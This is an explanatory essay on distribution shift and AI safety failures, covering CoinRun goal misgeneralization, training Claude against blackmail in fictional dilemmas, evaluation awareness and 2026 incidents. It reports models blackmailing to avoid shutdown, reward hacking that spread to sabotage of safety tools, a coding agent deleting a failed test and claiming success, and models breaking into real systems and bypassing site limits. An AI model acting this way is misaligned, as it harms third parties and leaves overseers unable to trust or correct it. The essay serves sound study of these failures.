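Some critics think that describing AI failures as distribution shift is empty. If a system caused no catastrophe in training but causes one in use, something about the situation must have changed, so every such catastrophe counts as distribution shift by definition. Inputs also shift all the time without causing harm, so the term doesn't single out the dangerous cases. One critic compared the description, in a deliberately unfair way, to saying that the main difficulty in making humans safe is that some of them now live in different places from their ancestors.

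The criticism is fair when "distribution shift" means only that something changed. Under the stricter definition given at the start, many failures don't count as distribution shift. The research assistant that invents data, for example, does so in training too. A failure that happens 3 times in a million will eventually appear in use even if the distribution of inputs never changes. Plaut also points to harm that arises when several AI agents interact, even though each one behaves safely on its own.

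When the distribution has changed, attributing a failure to the shift is useful only if it leads to a more specific, testable explanation. In the CoinRun video game described earlier, the agent ignored the coin once it was no longer at the right end of the level. The explanation is that the agent had learned to run to the right, so training with the coin in other places should help. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, researchers found that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training levels solved the problem.

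Critics also object that the danger comes from how a system reasons, not from changes in its surroundings. Plaut describes the move from supervised to unsupervised work as the shift that leads a deceptive AI to misbehave. But an honest AI could behave well after the same shift, so the shift can't be the whole explanation. Preventing the failure would therefore require knowing about the AI's motives. Judging the in-distribution safety argument requires knowing only that the deceptive AI's good record under supervision did not predict what it would do later.

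The danger would remain even if theorists stopped assuming a fixed distribution. Some learning methods have a limit on their total number of errors that holds for inputs in any order, so it requires no assumption about shift. But a limit of, for example, ten errors over a system's lifetime doesn't determine when those errors occur. A system that could recognize when a wrong answer would do lasting damage could answer correctly until then, give the wrong answer, and still stay within the limit.

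## How AI models behave on inputs unlike their training data

A hospital model usually makes more mistakes on patients unlike those in its training data. On unfamiliar inputs, an AI agent can also remain skilled but use that skill for something its developers didn't want. Researchers have studied this second kind of failure in game-playing agents and language models, and accuracy figures from medicine or credit are little guide to it.

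### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, the video game described earlier, in which an agent ran past the coin because every training level had its coin at the right end. Langosco and colleagues reported this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and distinguished goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The CoinRun agent still reached the end of the level safely, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal.

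The agent received a reward of 1 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end would have been practically the same on every training level. An agent with either goal would therefore have scored equally well, so training did not favor the intended goal of getting the coin.

A score alone can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In the *CoinRun* (2023) experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved the coins to random places, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent picked up coins in passing, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

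Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level, even though coins in the other 80% lay outside the support of its training distribution. The varied placement meant that getting the coin and reaching the end earned different rewards during training.

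### Training language models on ethical dilemmas

Language models are harder to study this way, because nobody can list all the goals that would fit their training. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behavior out. It mostly studies two Claude models whose pretraining finished before the blackmail scenario became public, so the models could not have read about it.

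The main measure was how often a model took the harmful option, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The first method trained the model on tens of millions of tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI did not take the harmful option. In a second version, the AI's answers also explained the ethical reasons for its choice. In a third dataset, a person rather than the AI faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the AI gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

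| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, harmless choice | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Although the advice dataset was the least like the test, it matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior, while training on dilemmas like the test brought no improvement on that audit. The two methods looked equally good on the three scenarios alone.

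Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never chose blackmail. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with newer methods.

When the researchers trained on advice but left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. They suspect the rewritten answers work because they teach reasons as well as correct choices, but they don't have a full explanation.

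They also tried training on documents before any training on conversations. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI systems behaving well. None was written to resemble the tests, but training on a large set of them lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

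Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, but in the tests the model worked as an agent that could, for example, send emails. They argue that the model had no training for that situation and fell back on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Test scores also improved faster when tool descriptions and more varied instructions were added to some training conversations, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

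This explanation fits the evidence, but a different name could also signal that the scenario is fiction, in which case the model might be writing a story rather than showing how it would act. The tests also cover a limited set of dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues don't treat a score of zero on them as a guarantee. Nor do they expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

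### How far good and bad behavior carry over

Another team at the same company is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out, while Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of many datasets. Their first and most obvious dataset also generalized poorly.

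New scenarios have also exposed new failures. In July 2026, after the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript. The newer training may not have reached these failures, or nobody may have looked for them before.

Broader evidence suggests that good behavior can carry over to unfamiliar inputs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used public benchmarks to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits made up of long conversations, and on models up to 4.7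 times larger. These results are stronger evidence than better scores on the original benchmarks, but each new test still measured a failure that the researchers had already defined.

Bad behavior rewarded in training can also lead to much worse behavior in other situations. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. An experimental model trained on real coding tasks went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this.

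Training on broader data may have a drawback. With a fixed amount of computing, more varied training may favor strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward for its own sake could be one of them.

Training on more kinds of task gives a strategy that works on all of them a larger advantage over a trick that works on only one. Suppose a developer has enough compute for a million training episodes, divided equally among the kinds of task. The trick can earn rewards in 100,000 episodes if there are 10 kinds of task, but in only 10,000 if there are 100. The strategy that works on every kind can earn rewards in all one million episodes in either case.

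In CoinRun, only the strategy the designers wanted worked in every varied level. But a language model could do well in every environment either by doing what its users want or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Adding environments helps to separate these two strategies only if some of the new environments reward them differently. If the graders in every environment miss the same faults, more variety could strengthen the second strategy.

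### Safety tests as a distribution

Developers usually judge these methods by safety tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when a company calls a model safer than the last one, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built. The distribution of test inputs may differ from both the training distribution and the deployment distribution, so a failure rate measured on those tests is a good guide to real use only if their inputs resemble the ones the model receives in deployment.

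A model's behavior in tests can be worse or better than its behavior in real use. Testers often write scenarios that put a model under unusual pressure, so a 22% blackmail rate in a test does not mean that 22% of real conversations would end in blackmail. A test can also be too easy if it leaves out a combination of circumstances that real users create.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared models' behavior in tests and in real use at OpenAI. They looked at long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only when someone is checking.

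One way to avoid the problem is to examine real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public dataset and the research group's own use, so the figures may not hold for all coding agents. This kind of study can also find harm only after it has happened.

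### Whether models can tell a test from real use

If a model can tell it is being tested, its results may not show how it behaves outside tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's published figures for its recent models. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity during audits, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a specific choice it made.

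| Model | Audits scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse because it recognized the tests. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A model might output a statement that it is probably in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Measuring the effect would require running the same situation with and without the signs of a test.

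Counting written remarks such as "this looks like a test" would be less work, but it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could use the same ability to recognize a test without mentioning it.

Hsu and Arnesen changed what models were told. Stating only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the evaluation's correct purpose raised success rates substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered them. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may treat a restriction as a puzzle to solve. These results concern agents deciding what to do about obstacles, so they don't rule out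 a larger effect of test awareness in other settings, such as when a model has something to hide.

News is another possible clue that training is over, because a model could recognize that an event happened after its training cutoff. To do this reliably, it would have to distinguish events after the cutoff from earlier events it had never learned about. This appears difficult, since the measurements described earlier found that some models misstate their own cutoff or know little about the period just before it.

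A date in the prompt or a web search would make the inference much easier. But neither would distinguish real use from testing, since testers can put recent news into their tests or replay recent conversations.

### When a small difference matters more than a large one

The size of a shift in inputs is a poor guide to its effect on a model's behavior. Suppose a model was trained only on English, and 30% of its users switch from English to French. The total variation distance between the training and deployment inputs rises by 0.30, but the model will behave the same if it follows the same principles in both languages.

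Suppose instead that one conversation in 1,000 contains a sign that the model's actions will have real effects, and that no training input ever contained such a sign. The distance is only 0.001. A model that behaves badly only when it detects the sign will never do so in training, however long training lasts, but it could do so in every one of those conversations. The sign is dangerous because the model can recognize it and acts differently when it does. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment shows that a model can recognize a sign without acting on it, since telling the agents that they were in a test changed little.

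Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if harmful behavior in response to it could succeed. Such an input may look almost the same as a safe one. For example, an agent could have the same instructions and files in both cases, but a command that reaches a simulated server in the safe case would reach a real one in the dangerous case.

### Cybersecurity tests on the real internet

In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic examined in September 2026, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In four incidents, models broke into real systems belonging to other organizations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

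Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. To find out how much this belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that the attack was not allowed, the model went ahead much less often. Recognizing that the situation was real was therefore not enough to make the model act safely.

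Unfamiliar circumstances probably contributed to the misbehavior. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets, and its checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. But the company did not consider the failures a new kind. It had already seen milder cases in which models interpreted evidence in whatever way favored continuing, or continued a task despite the risk of harm. The new situation may have made an existing tendency much more harmful.

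In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the experiment can't establish whether they would have done the same on the real internet. In a separate test that was not part of training, adding more alignment training environments made models less likely to interpret evidence in a biased way, which is some evidence that better behavior carried over.

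### The October 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a different and less serious group of incidents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases identified so far had minimal effects.

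According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about a homicide on a police department's website, claiming to recall a person who matched the description and leaving the name and contact fields empty.

If a model submits a false tip with no contact details through a real online form, the tip alone does not show whether unfamiliar inputs were the cause. A model trained mostly on simulated websites might treat the real form as another exercise, but a model that completes any form it finds, regardless of the consequences, could submit the same tip.

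Other details suggest that novel inputs weren't the cause. Forms, fees and download limits are common on the web, so an agent that searches for information will come across them often. Two of the four categories consist of getting around a limit to finish a task. Training could encourage this on familiar inputs if it rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalize the method. In that case, the first premise of the in-distribution safety argument would be false, because the behavior would already have been unacceptable in training.

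Researchers could separate the two explanations by rerunning the records, as Anthropic did for the cybersecurity incidents. They could replace only the website, using a kind common in training, and in a separate run remove only the restriction. If Claude worked around restrictions just as often on familiar websites, novelty would be an unlikely cause. The list of incidents isn't enough to settle this, because it doesn't show how often Claude met similar restrictions and stopped.

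Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites during testing, but it also makes the tests less like deployment, where many agents have live access. Behavior that depends on a website being real may now appear only after release.
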